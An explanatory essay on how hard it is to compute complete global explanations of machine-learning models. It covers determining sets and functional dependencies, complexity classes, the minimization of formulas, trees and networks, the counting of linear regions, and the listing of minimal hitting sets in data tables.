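# How hard it is to find every dependency between inputs and targets, and what this means for explaining a whole model

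## What a complete global explanation would contain, and what "NP-hard" means

A global explanation of a machine-learning model describes how the model behaves on every input it could receive, while a local explanation covers a single prediction. An applicant whose loan was turned down by a bank's model wants a local explanation, and a regulator deciding whether the bank may use the model at all wants a global one. One branch of interpretability, or explainable AI, studies how much computation it takes to produce a correct explanation of a given model. A complete global explanation requires discovering all the dependencies between inputs and output. This involves several different problems, which are often grouped together as "NP-hard" and assumed to be hopeless. Some are harder than "NP-hard" suggests, some are easy for the right kind of model, and one is limited by something other than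 computing time.

### Models, tables and dependencies

A model here is a function that assigns one output to each combination of input values. For simplicity, Barceló, Monet and colleagues let every input and the output be 0 or 1 in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, so a model with n inputs is a function from {0,1}ⁿ to {0,1}. A spam filter with inputs such as "contains a link" and "sender is in the address book" fits this description. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) use the same setting in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* and note that many of their results carry over to real-valued inputs.

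Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of everything else in it. Two input values settle that one decision, which makes them a local sufficient reason. They need not settle other decisions: for a short paper in large type, the verdict may hang on the references. The global version has to hold wherever one starts. Bassan and colleagues call a set S of inputs a global sufficient reason of a model f if, for all inputs x and z,

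f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x).

In other words, for any input, changing the values outside S never changes the output. "Determining set" is a shorter name for such a set, and it also applies to tables of data. A determining set is minimal if dropping any input from it would leave a set that no longer determines the output.

Database researchers studied the table version first and call it a functional dependency. Under the definition in *The Complexity of Dependency Detection and Discovery in Relational Databases* (Bläsius, Friedrich and Schirneck, 2021), a set of columns X determines a column a if any two rows with the same values in X also have the same value in a. In the paper's example, a small address list, the area code determines the city. Name and area code together also determine the city, but that pair is not minimal because the name is unnecessary. The column being determined is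 the target. In an explanation of a trained model, the target is the model's output.

The two definitions look nearly identical and are easy to confuse. A table with three inputs and four rows is enough to show the difference.

| A | B | C | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Y equals C in every row. It also equals A xor B, which is 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1. So the table has two minimal determining sets, {C} and {A, B}. But the table holds only four of the eight combinations of three binary inputs. The rules "Y = C" and "Y = A xor B" disagree on all of the other four (001, 010, 100 and 111), so as models over all eight inputs they are different functions.

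They also depend on different inputs. An input is relevant if changing it changes the output for at least one setting of the other inputs. Only C is relevant in the model "Y = C", and only A and B are relevant in "Y = A xor B". The model "Y = C and (A or B)" also fits the four rows, and all three of its inputs are relevant. Altogether, 16 models fit the table, one for each way of filling in the four missing outputs.

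A dependency in data is therefore not necessarily a dependency in the model. If {C} determines a model's output over all eight inputs, it also does so in any table of that model's outputs, but a table can contain dependencies that the model lacks. Someone who trains a network on these four rows has to look at the network, not just the table, to find out which rule it has learned. If C is a checksum that some other program always computes from A and B, the four missing rows never occur and the rules are interchangeable in practice. The difference between the rules matters if the checksum can fail, because the missing rows can then occur.

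A complete global explanation would name every determining set, meaning every set of inputs that fixes the output, and give the rule by which each set fixes it. The sets alone are not enough because "Y = C" and "Y = not C" have the same determining set but opposite outputs.

### Polynomial time, NP and coNP

Do the models "Y = C" and "Y = A xor B" ever disagree? For three inputs anyone can look, but the question also has a form that works at any size. Consider the formula

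(A or B or C) and (A or not B or not C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not A or not B or C).

Each bracket is false for exactly one combination of values, and together the four brackets exclude the four rows of the table. The formula is true exactly when the two models disagree. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of values makes a given formula true. When each bracket contains three variables or negated variables, as here, the problem is called 3-SAT.

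Trying every assignment takes eight attempts for this formula and about 10⁹⁰ for one with 300 variables. Computer scientists consider an algorithm fast in principle if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT.

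Checking a proposed answer is easy. Given A = 0, B = 0, C = 1, one only has to confirm that each bracket is true. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, such as this assignment, that a computer can check in polynomial time. coNP is the class in which every "no" has one. "Do these two models agree on all inputs?" is in coNP, because a single input on which they differ proves that the answer is "no". If they agree on every input, there may be no short proof that they do.

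A record from route planning shows how much harder it can be to prove that a route is the shortest than to check its length. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) recounts that in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. Anyone with the map data could add up the distances, but proving that no shorter trip existed took another fourteen months. The whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single processor. Explaining a model globally is much like that proof, since a statement about all inputs is a statement that no counterexample exists.

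A reduction compares the difficulty of two problems by translating one into the other in polynomial time while preserving the answer. For example, any formula can be treated as a model whose inputs are the formula's variables. This model and one that always outputs 0 differ on some input exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, so a fast method for detecting differences between models would also be a fast method for SAT. To show that an explanation task is hard, one translates a known hard problem into that task. People often get this backwards, but translating the task into SAT shows only that a SAT solver can do it.

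A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete. Similarly, a problem is coNP-complete if it is in coNP and every problem in coNP reduces to it. One example, from the reduction just given, is verifying the very short global explanation "the output is always 0" for models written as formulas.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, it rules out a general-purpose tool guaranteed to be both correct and fast on every instance, but particular instances may still be quick to solve. The Swedish tour is a large instance of an NP-hard problem, and researchers solved it. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could coexist with SAT solvers and neural nets that do fine on the problems people care about. Similarly, Bläsius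 and colleagues report that detecting dependencies in tables is NP-complete, yet detection algorithms often perform well on practical datasets. A hardness theorem about models in general is therefore weak evidence about any particular model.

### What the hardness results assume

Whether P equals NP is an open question as of early December 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the solution, lists the problem as unsolved, and Fortnow wrote on 3 December that he expected no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Claims that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for an explanation task therefore depend on the unstated assumption that P does not equal NP.

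The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, held that 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI, and shortly afterwards Anthropic, refuted it. The new algorithm, described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), decides 3-SAT in time 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))), up to a polynomial factor. The exponent grows a little more slowly than n, so the running time is slightly less than exponential but still far more than polynomial. "NP-hard" does not mean "needs exponential time", which was never part of the definition and is now known to be false for 3-SAT.

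Little changes for anyone who has to explain a model. The algorithm gives nothing new for some other NP-complete problems, such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that it will never beat the solvers already used in practice. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many lower bounds derived from the disproved hypothesis still hold, with a tiny loss in the exponent, if an older conjecture from 1990 is true. The algorithms do not refute that conjecture. The proof in November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, concerns computing with additions and multiplications. It does not settle whether P ≠ NP, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains.

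Three further notions come up in the explanation literature.

Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma-two-p") is the class of problems that NP could solve if given instant answers to coNP questions. These problems typically have the form "is there a choice such that, for all cases, something holds?" Many requests for an explanation have this form, such as "is there a set of at most k input values that, when held fixed, keeps the output the same however the others vary?" Barceló and colleagues prove that, for the multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network, answering this question about a single prediction is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which most theorists believe is strictly harder than NP-complete.

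#P is the class of counting problems that goes with NP. SAT is the problem of whether a satisfying assignment exists; #SAT is the problem of how many there are (four, for the formula above). Counting comes in as soon as an explanation is allowed to be approximate. In the model "Y = C and (A or B)", pick an input at random, keep C and redraw A and B: the output stays the same with probability 13/16. So C alone nearly determines the output, and the number that says how nearly is the result of a count.

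Fixed-parameter tractability describes whether a problem is hard only because the solution sought is large. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a polynomial in the input length, where k is a chosen parameter, often the size of the solution, and f may grow arbitrarily fast. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, compares two graph problems. Vertex Cover looks for k points that touch every edge. The cover must include an endpoint of every edge, so an algorithm can pick an uncovered edge, try each of its two endpoints, and repeat this k times, which gives 2^k branches. Clique looks for k points that are all connected to each other, and the simple method checks every set of k points. With 1,000 points and k = 10, that is 1,024 branches for Vertex Cover and roughly 2.6 × 10²³ sets for Clique. Clique is complete for a class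 named W[1]. The hardest problems in the next class up, W[2], include the search for a hitting set of size k, which is a set that shares at least one element with each set in a given collection. Theorists believe that no problem hard for either class is fixed-parameter tractable. That belief is also unproved, and the events of the autumn did not overturn it either. If it is true, a W[2]-hard search for an explanation is likely to stay hard even when the explanation is short.

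### Four questions behind one slogan

"Discovering all dependencies is NP-hard" can be a claim about any of four things.

A complete table has eight rows for three binary inputs and 1,048,576 for 20. Some models have regularities that allow a much shorter description, such as "Y = C". Most functions have no such regularities, and the difficulty is the length of the description itself, which neither a faster algorithm nor a proof that P = NP would reduce.

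The answer to which inputs matter at all is short, at most a list of all the inputs, but it is hard to get right. We can prove that the input C is relevant by finding two settings of the inputs that differ only in C and give different outputs, but to prove that C is irrelevant we have to rule out every such pair.

The four-row table has two minimal determining sets, but larger tables can have exponentially many, so just printing the list can take exponential time. A fairer standard is output-polynomial time, which means time polynomial in the combined size of the input and the list. It is not known whether any algorithm can meet that standard for tables. By contrast, Bassan and colleagues prove that a model considered over all possible inputs always has exactly one minimal determining set, even though a single prediction can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons.

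The best determining set is the smallest one, which in the example table is {C}, with one column fewer than {A, B}. Deciding whether some set of at most k columns in a table determines the target is NP-complete, and Bläsius and colleagues show that it is W[2]-complete in k. When a set must determine a model's output exactly over all possible inputs, the only minimal set consists of the relevant inputs, so it is also the smallest. There can again be a choice between sets if a set may be slightly wrong or only has to work on realistic inputs.

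Even for the same question, the type of model can change whether the local or the global version is harder. Bassan and colleagues compare the search for a smallest sufficient set across model types, including linear models and decision trees, the two that people most often call interpretable. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold, the local version takes polynomial time and the global version is coNP-complete. For a decision tree, the global version takes polynomial time and the local version is NP-complete.

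## How long a complete description is, and how hard the shortest one is to find

The most straightforward complete explanation of a model is its full table, which lists the output for every combination of inputs. With n binary inputs the table has 2^n rows, so at one bit per output it takes 2^n bits to store the outputs. For 40 inputs that is 1.1 trillion bits, or about 137 gigabytes. Nobody could read it all, so a usable explanation has to be shorter.

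### Why most functions have no short description

Each of the table's 2^n rows can have the output 0 or 1, whatever the other rows contain, so there are 2^(2^n) functions of n binary inputs, or 256 for three inputs. Suppose a description is a string of bits in some language. There are only 2^(k+1) − 1 strings of at most k bits, and each describes at most one function, so fewer than one function in 1,024 has a description at least 11 bits shorter than its table.

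The argument works for English, Python or logical formulas, as long as we choose the language before seeing the function. A language chosen afterwards could give the function a one-letter name, but the definition of that name would have to contain the bits the name leaves out. A similar limit applies to circuits, which are wiring diagrams of simple logic gates. *Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (2025) shows that circuits with n inputs and up to about 2^n/n gates can solve only a share of all problems that is negligible in a technical sense. For 40 inputs, 2^n/n is about 27 billion.

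This argument does not apply to trained networks, because a network is already a complete description of the function it computes. A small network with 40 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and one output has 42,001 weights and biases. At 32 bits each, they take up 168 kilobytes, about 800,000 times less than the table. Any function this network computes is therefore among the tiny minority that have short descriptions.

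The weight file is still a poor explanation, because a reader can use it to compute the output for any single input but cannot see from it which inputs matter or when. Whether the same function has a shorter or more readable description depends heavily on the language the description is written in.

### One function in five languages

Parity is the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. "Y = A xor B" is parity with two inputs. The length of a description of parity varies greatly from one language to another.

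| Language | Length for n inputs | Length for 40 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Or of ands | 2^(n−1) terms | 550 billion terms |
| Decision tree | 2^n leaves | 1.1 trillion leaves |
| Nested and, or, not | roughly n² variable occurrences | 1,792 occurrences |
| ReLU network, one hidden layer | n hidden neurons | 40 neurons |
| English | one sentence | one sentence |

An "or of ands" is a list of conditions such as "A and not B", and the output is 1 if any of them is true. For parity, every condition has to mention all n inputs, because a condition that left one out would stay true when that input changed, even though the parity would change. Each condition therefore covers only one row of the truth table, and since half of the 2^n rows have the output 1, the list needs 2^(n-1) conditions. Decision trees have the same problem, because a branch that ends before testing every input gives the same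 answer for rows of both parities.

Nesting makes the description much shorter. A formula can compute the parity of each half of the inputs and combine the two results. This repeats the formula for each half twice, so doubling the number of inputs roughly quadruples the length. A neural network can add up the inputs instead. If s is the number of ones, the expression s − 2·max(0, s−1) + 2·max(0, s−2) − … alternates between 0 and 1 as s increases. Each term takes one ReLU, a neuron that outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, or 0 if that is negative. Buchfuhrer (2008), in *The complexity of formula minimization*, points out that a single xor gate with n inputs also computes parity.

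A poor choice of language can hide a simple rule. Suppose a model computes the parity of 40 bits, which one sentence can describe exactly, and someone trains a surrogate decision tree with a million leaves to imitate it. Any leaf reached without testing all 40 bits is right for exactly half of the inputs that reach it, so the tree's fidelity over all possible inputs is at most 50.00005%. Someone looking at that tree might conclude that the model behaves randomly.

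### The shortest formula

Choosing a language still leaves the problem of finding a short description in it. For logical formulas, the problem is to decide, given a number k and a formula built from "and", "or" and "not", whether there is an equivalent formula with at most k occurrences of variables. Buchfuhrer proves that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a result also published with Chris Umans as *The Complexity of Boolean Formula Minimization* (2008). As is typical of that class, the question is whether something exists (a short formula) that meets a condition for all inputs (agreeing with the original).

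The proof hides a covering problem inside a formula. Take a formula D and some variables x₁ to xₙ, and suppose that every input either makes D true or sets at least one of these variables to 0. How few of the conditions "not xᵢ" are enough to cover everything that D misses? Buchfuhrer adds a new variable z and considers the formula

D or (z and (not x₁ or not x₂ or … or not xₙ)).

When z is 0, this formula is D, so any equivalent formula must be able to compute D. When z is 1, the equivalent formula can drop every condition that the remaining ones make redundant. With some adjustments to block shortcuts, the length of the shortest equivalent formula gives the smallest number of conditions needed. The method must first find the shortest length for D, so it uses the hypothetical solver several times rather than once, which makes it a Turing reduction.

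Because finding the shortest formula is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even instant answers to every SAT question would not let us find it in polynomial time, unless the hierarchy of complexity classes above NP collapses. Buchfuhrer shows that the problem is still Σ₂ᵖ-complete under Turing reductions in a richer language, an or of ands of xors, which can express parity very briefly.

Chip designers face this problem all the time, and their heuristics routinely handle fairly large instances. These heuristics can return a shorter equivalent formula without proving that it is the shortest. If they don't find a short formula, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

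### The smallest tree

Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved the best-known hardness result for decision trees in 1976. Given a finite set of objects and a list of permitted yes-or-no tests, the problem is to find the tree that identifies each object with the fewest tests on average. This problem, which does not concern trained models, is NP-complete even if the answer to each test is yes for at most three objects.

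Finding the smallest decision tree equivalent to a given one is a different problem. Zantema and Bodlaender proved in 2000 that it is NP-hard, as *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) recounts, and Sieling later proved that even getting within a constant factor of the smallest size is hard. *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* and *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) both prove that the problem is still hard when the new tree has to match the old one only on a given set of inputs.

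Still, it is easier to check whether two trees always give the same output than whether two formulas do. A computer can go through all pairs of leaves, one from each tree, that have different outputs and check whether any input reaches both. A proposed smaller tree is therefore easy to verify, which puts the problem in NP.

*Truth Table Minimization of Computational Models* (2013) notes that, given the full table, an algorithm can find a smallest tree in time polynomial in the table's size. It can build this tree from smaller ones, because the best tree for a block of rows splits on some input and uses the best trees for the two halves. There are 3^n such blocks, since each input is fixed at 0, fixed at 1 or left open. That is 3.5 billion for 20 inputs, which is feasible, and about 10¹⁹ for 40. Finding the smallest circuit may be hard even with the full table. Whether this problem is NP-complete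 is an old open question, according to *XOR-SE in PTIME* (Jackman, 2026).

Tolerating some error can make the search much easier. Mehta and Raghavan's method starts from certain other descriptions of a function, such as a flowchart that never tests the same input twice on one path. It finds a tree that approximates the function as closely as desired and is no larger than the smallest exact tree. The method takes quasi-polynomial time, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. However, the tree may be wrong on some inputs, possibly including the ones that matter.

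### The best equation

Symbolic regression searches for a mathematical expression that fits a data table, such as the law of gravitation from measured masses, distances and forces. Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, define it as finding the expression with the smallest error among those built from a chosen set of operations, variables and constants. Their definition has no penalty for length, so their theorem doesn't directly show that finding the shortest expression is NP-hard.

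The proof needs only addition and a single row of data. If the inputs are 6, 10 and 15 and the target is 31, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ fits exactly. If the target is 29, no expression fits, because no combination of sixes, tens and fifteens adds up to 29. Deciding whether copies of given numbers can add up to a given total is the unbounded subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. Virgolin and Pissis show that allowing arbitrary constants does not make the problem easier, because adding a second row that is all zeros forces the constant to be 0.

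This is a narrow basis for claims about explaining a model. The hard instances need numbers with many digits, because a computer can tabulate the reachable totals when the totals are small. They also concern a fixed table, whereas anyone who could query a model that adds up its inputs in this way could enter (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and read off how often each input occurs. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) also describes the subset-sum proof as limited and offers another, based on finding a suitable tree in a graph of symbols.

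Many programs use genetic programming, which keeps a population of expressions, recombines parts of them and retains the ones that fit best. Virgolin and Pissis explain that such methods cannot guarantee finding the best expression, and that exact methods consider only a small part of the possible expressions.

### Smaller networks and linear regions

The explanation could be a smaller network, but the smallest one is hard to find. Lee (2026) shows in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that it is NP-hard to find the fewest hidden neurons a two-hidden-layer ReLU network needs to stay within a given tolerance of a given ReLU network, even when the networks have a single real-valued input. The proof constructs the given network from a 3-SAT formula. If the formula is unsatisfiable, zero hidden neurons are enough, and if it is satisfiable, a network with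 d inputs needs at least d + 2. So it is already hard to tell whether the original network differs appreciably from the constant 0.

A ReLU network can also be described as a list of cases. Its input space splits into finitely many linear regions, and within each one the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A list of every region and its formula is a complete global explanation. The parity network above has 41 regions for 40 inputs, but a hidden layer of 100 neurons over 10 inputs can produce about 19 trillion.

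Even the number of regions depends on how a region is defined. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six definitions in the literature that are not equivalent. For a small network that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)), they give counts from three to seven. The definitions with the lower counts depend only on the function the network computes, while the one with the highest count separates inputs that activate different neurons, even where the output formula is the same.

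For networks with one hidden layer, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether there is more than one region. Each neuron bends the function along a hyperplane (a line, if there are two inputs), so the computer only has to check whether the bends along each hyperplane cancel out. Counting the regions exactly is #P-hard, because counting the pieces into which hyperplanes cut space is a special case.

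With two hidden layers, the yes-or-no question becomes NP-complete under the four definitions that depend only on the function. Stargalla and colleagues turn a logical formula into a network whose output is 0 everywhere except for a small bump around each satisfying assignment. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the network has a single region. Real-valued inputs can "half-satisfy" a formula, for instance by setting every variable to 1/2, so the network includes a term that pushes the output down to 0 away from the corners where every input is 0 or 1.

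The same construction shows that checking whether two networks compute the same function is coNP-complete for networks with two or more hidden layers, while for one hidden layer it takes polynomial time. Someone who proposes a smaller network as an exact explanation therefore may not be able to prove that it is exact. Even approximating the number of regions is hard, because with three or more hidden layers and n inputs, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks with one region from networks with at least 2^n + 1. The paper's bound on running time depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but its NP- and #P-hardness results do not.

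These are worst cases. Stargalla and colleagues mention evidence that networks trained by gradient descent have fewer regions than they could, but leave open whether this allows faster counting. Several existing algorithms list only the regions inside a bounded part of the input space, so their lists do not cover inputs outside it.

### Does a simpler explanation have to be wrong somewhere?

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) argues that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from it on some input. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length of the shortest program that computes the function f. Switching to another general-purpose programming language changes K by at most a constant, because the new program can include an interpreter for the old language. Decision trees are not a general-purpose language, which is why parity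 can be much longer as a tree than as a program.

Under the theorem, any explanation g with K(g) < K(f) − c, for some constant c, must differ from f on at least one input. If g and f agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption. The argument is correct, but the result is true almost by definition.

The theorem holds only if "simpler" means having a shorter shortest program than the function has. People usually compare an explanation with the network's weights instead, and the claim is false for that comparison. Suppose the 168-kilobyte network has learned 40-input parity exactly. Its weight file is then a very long description of a simple function, and the ten-character Python expression "sum(x) % 2" gives the right output for every input.

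The theorem also doesn't show whether a particular model has a short exact explanation, because no algorithm can compute K in general. Failing to find a shorter program doesn't prove that the current description is the shortest. Length is also an imperfect measure of readability. Rao equates K with the mental effort needed to understand a function, but the shortest program may be cryptic, and a longer one with named intermediate steps may be much easier to follow.

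If an explanation is too simple, the theorem guarantees only that it is wrong on at least one input, which could be one in a trillion. Rao also claims that the average error must be above zero for any distribution of inputs, but this does not follow. A model could follow a one-line rule on all inputs that can occur and an arbitrary lookup table on all the others. The one-line rule is then much simpler than the model and has an average error of zero. Rao's proof fails here because it leaves out the bits needed to add the lookup table back.

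Rao's proof shows that for almost every function of n binary inputs, any explanation up to about 18% as long as the full table is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, but storing three quarters of the table and using the more common output for the rest gives the wrong output on at most an eighth of the inputs. For 40 inputs, 18% of the table is still about 25 gigabytes, so for a typical function, accepting a moderate number of errors does not make a readable explanation possible. Trained networks do not compute typical functions, as their file sizes show.

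Rao uses results like these to derive a "regulatory impossibility theorem", according to which no rules can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error. This is plausible if "unrestricted" includes models whose functions have no description short enough to read. But the theorem does not show that any particular model in use is one of these, so it gives regulators no reason to stop asking for an accurate explanation of a specific model.

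## Listing every set of inputs that determines a target in a data table

A determining set is a set of inputs that fixes the target. We can find every determining set in a data table by comparing rows, but there can be far too many to write down.

The results below concern exact dependencies in a fixed table. These dependencies need not hold for the model behind the table, as the four-row table in the first section showed, and in a small sample many sets of inputs determine the target only by chance.

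### Comparing pairs of rows

A set of inputs determines the target if no two rows agree on the whole set but have different targets. For each pair of rows with different targets, the difference set is the set of inputs on which the two rows differ. A set of inputs determines the target exactly when it contains at least one input from every difference set, because otherwise two rows with different targets would agree on the whole set. A set that meets this condition is called a hitting set of the difference sets, so the minimal determining sets are the minimal hitting sets.

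In the four-row table from the first section, Y is 0 when A, B and C are 000 or 110, and 1 when they are 011 or 101. That gives four pairs of rows with different Y values to compare.

| Rows compared | Inputs that differ |
|---|---|
| 000 and 011 | B, C |
| 000 and 101 | A, C |
| 110 and 011 | A, C |
| 110 and 101 | B, C |

The only distinct difference sets are {B, C} and {A, C}. C is in both, so {C} is a determining set. A determining set without C must include B from the first and A from the second, so {A, B} is the only other minimal determining set.

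Computing the difference sets takes polynomial time, but it can still be slow. With a million rows and a target that is 0 or 1, there can be 250 billion pairs of rows to compare. Most of the resulting sets are unnecessary. If one difference set contains another, any set of inputs that hits the smaller one also hits the larger one, so we can discard the larger one.

### A small table with a million answers

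Suppose a table has 21 rows and 40 inputs, arranged in 20 pairs. In the first row, the inputs and the target are all 0. Each of the other 20 rows has ones in a different pair, zeros in the other inputs, and a target of 1. Two rows have different targets only if one of them is the first row, so the difference sets are the 20 pairs. A minimal determining set contains exactly one input from each pair, so this table of 861 entries has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, minimal determining sets. With 50 pairs and 51 rows, there would be about 10¹⁵.

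In this example, the instruction "choose one input from each pair" describes the whole list. The difference sets always give a complete description of this kind, and there are never more of them than pairs of rows. They can be used to check quickly whether a proposed set determines the target, but they do not directly show which determining set is smallest or how many determining sets there are.

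Long lists also occur in real data. *Redundancy-Driven Top-k Functional Dependency Discovery* (Wan and Han, 2026) reports 982,631 minimal dependencies in a table about flights with only 1,000 rows and 109 columns. That total covers every column as a target, so each target has about 9,000 determining sets on average.

### Returning only the top few

Wan and Han's program returns only the k dependencies with the highest redundancy count, which is the number of rows minus the number of distinct combinations of values in the determining set. Their example is a five-row table with columns for ID, flight number and airport of origin. The ID and the flight number each determine the origin. The table has five different IDs, so the ID scores 0, and two different flight numbers, so the flight number scores 3. The ID's low score makes sense because an ID determines every other column just by being different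 in every row.

The program can skip most of the search because adding a column to a set never raises its score. It keeps the best k dependencies found so far and abandons a branch when an upper bound on the scores in that branch is too low, and it still returns exactly the top k. On the flight table, finding the top 10 took 0.17 seconds, while listing and ranking every dependency took 195 seconds.

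That comparison exaggerates the advantage. Wan and Han's baseline was their own Java version of the FDhits algorithm. Its creators report that the original program lists all 982,631 dependencies in about 2.5 seconds, though on a different machine. On many tables with fewer columns, Wan and Han found little difference between the two approaches, and the top-k search was sometimes slower.

The ranking can also leave out dependencies needed to explain a model. It gives higher scores to sets whose values repeat often, which is useful for removing duplicated data from a database. If a model's output depends on several precise measurements, nearly every row may have a different combination of values, and the set that explains the output will then score close to 0. The program excludes sets that score exactly 0, which account for about a quarter of the dependencies in the flight table.

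The score is also easy to misread. In a survey table with 4,746 rows, two columns together determine gender with a redundancy count of 4,739. The difference of 7 is the number of distinct combinations of values in the two columns. Wan and Han interpret it as seven rows that violate the dependency, but by their own definition, a dependency has no violations.

### How hard it is to find one set, or all of them

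Deciding whether some set of at most k inputs determines the target is NP-complete, and W[2]-complete in k. Bläsius and colleagues prove the W[2]-completeness with tables much like the one with 20 pairs. For any collection of sets, they build a table with one row of zeros and one row for each set, which has nonzero values in exactly the columns that belong to that set. With a suitable target column, the determining sets of this table are the hitting sets of the collection. Finding a small hitting set is one of the 21 problems Richard Karp showed to be NP-complete in 1972, and it is W[2]-complete in the size of the hitting set.

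The same construction also implies that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a determining set at most (1 − ε) ln n times as large as the smallest one, where n is the number of inputs and ε is any positive constant.

It is still unknown how hard it is to list all the minimal determining sets for one target. Bläsius and colleagues prove that this task is equivalent to the transversal hypergraph problem, which is to list all minimal hitting sets of a given collection of sets. They translate each problem into the other, with solutions matching one to one, so an output-polynomial algorithm for either problem would give one for both.

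Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan published the fastest known algorithm in 1996. It takes time N^O(log N / log log N), where N is the combined size of the input and the finished list. The exponent grows with N, so this is not output-polynomial time, but the growth is very slow. With logarithms to base 2, log N / log log N is about 4.6 when N is a million and 7.5 when N is a trillion, although the exponent may be larger than these values by a constant factor.

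Several papers from the second half of 2026 address the problem without settling it. In August, *Minimal-to-Maximal Conversion Search Is Not Output-Polynomial* (2026) called it the most important open question about listing problems. In October, *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman--Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing* (2026) confirmed that the 1996 algorithm still had the best known running time. The October paper's lower bounds apply only to Fredman and Khachiyan's algorithms, so a different algorithm could still be faster.

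*An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* (2026), also from October, came closest to an answer. Its lower bound would rule out any output-polynomial algorithm if the Exponential Time Hypothesis were true. That hypothesis was refuted the same month, so the bound's premise is false, though a slightly weaker form of the bound may survive under the older conjecture from 1990. As of early December 2026, the problem is still open. Output-polynomial algorithms exist for some special cases, such as when no difference set has more than some fixed number of inputs.

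Much of the theory concerns the yes-or-no question of whether a list of minimal determining sets is complete, given the difference sets. An algorithm that answers this question and supplies a missing set whenever there is one can build the whole list, one set at a time. The question is in coNP because a missing set proves that the answer is "no".

Testing whether two monotone DNF formulas are dual is unlikely to be coNP-complete, because Fredman and Khachiyan's algorithm solves the problem in quasi-polynomial time. If it were coNP-complete, SAT would also have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, far faster than any known, including the new one from October.

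### When every column can be a target

The inputs in a table can also determine each other. If the area code determines the city and the city determines the country, then the area code determines the country. A description of all the dependencies in the table can leave out the last one, because it follows from the other two. A cover is a list of dependencies from which all the others follow, and a minimum cover is one with the fewest dependencies possible.

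A cover can be much shorter than the full list of minimal dependencies. Suppose a table has 20 groups of three columns, aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ, and one more column, y. In each group, aᵢ and bᵢ each determine cᵢ, and the 20 c columns together determine y. A table with 81 rows can satisfy only these 41 dependencies and their consequences. Yet y has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, minimal determining sets, because each set contains one column from every group, and it can be any of the three.

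Suppose someone has a table and a list of dependencies that all hold in it. In *Completeness of Canonical Closure Representations Is coNP-Complete*, Babin (2026) proves that it is coNP-complete to decide whether all the table's other dependencies follow from the list. The proof settles a more general problem, open for about thirty years, about translating between a set of rules and a standard list of the largest sets that obey them. Deciding whether such a list is missing any sets is coNP-complete, even if every set on it is correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro found the main proof in July 2026, and Babin checked it.

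The proof turns a logical formula into a table and a set of dependencies, which act as rules. Each variable in the formula gets two columns, one for "true" and one for "false", and the table also has a column x and some helper columns. For example, the formula in the first section contained the bracket (A or B or C), which is false when A, B and C are all false. One rule is therefore that the columns "A false", "B false" and "C false" together determine the bracket's first helper column. A chain of further helpers then checks, one variable at a time, that at least one of the variable's two columns is present, and the last helper determines x. The columns for a full assignment therefore determine x under the rules exactly when the assignment makes some bracket false.

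The table has a row of zeros and one row for each set on the standard list that Babin constructs. Each of the other rows has zeros in the columns of its set and new values everywhere else, so it agrees with the row of zeros on exactly that set. All the rules hold in this table. But any two rows with different values of x differ in both columns of at least one variable, so every full assignment determines x in this table, whether or not it satisfies the formula.

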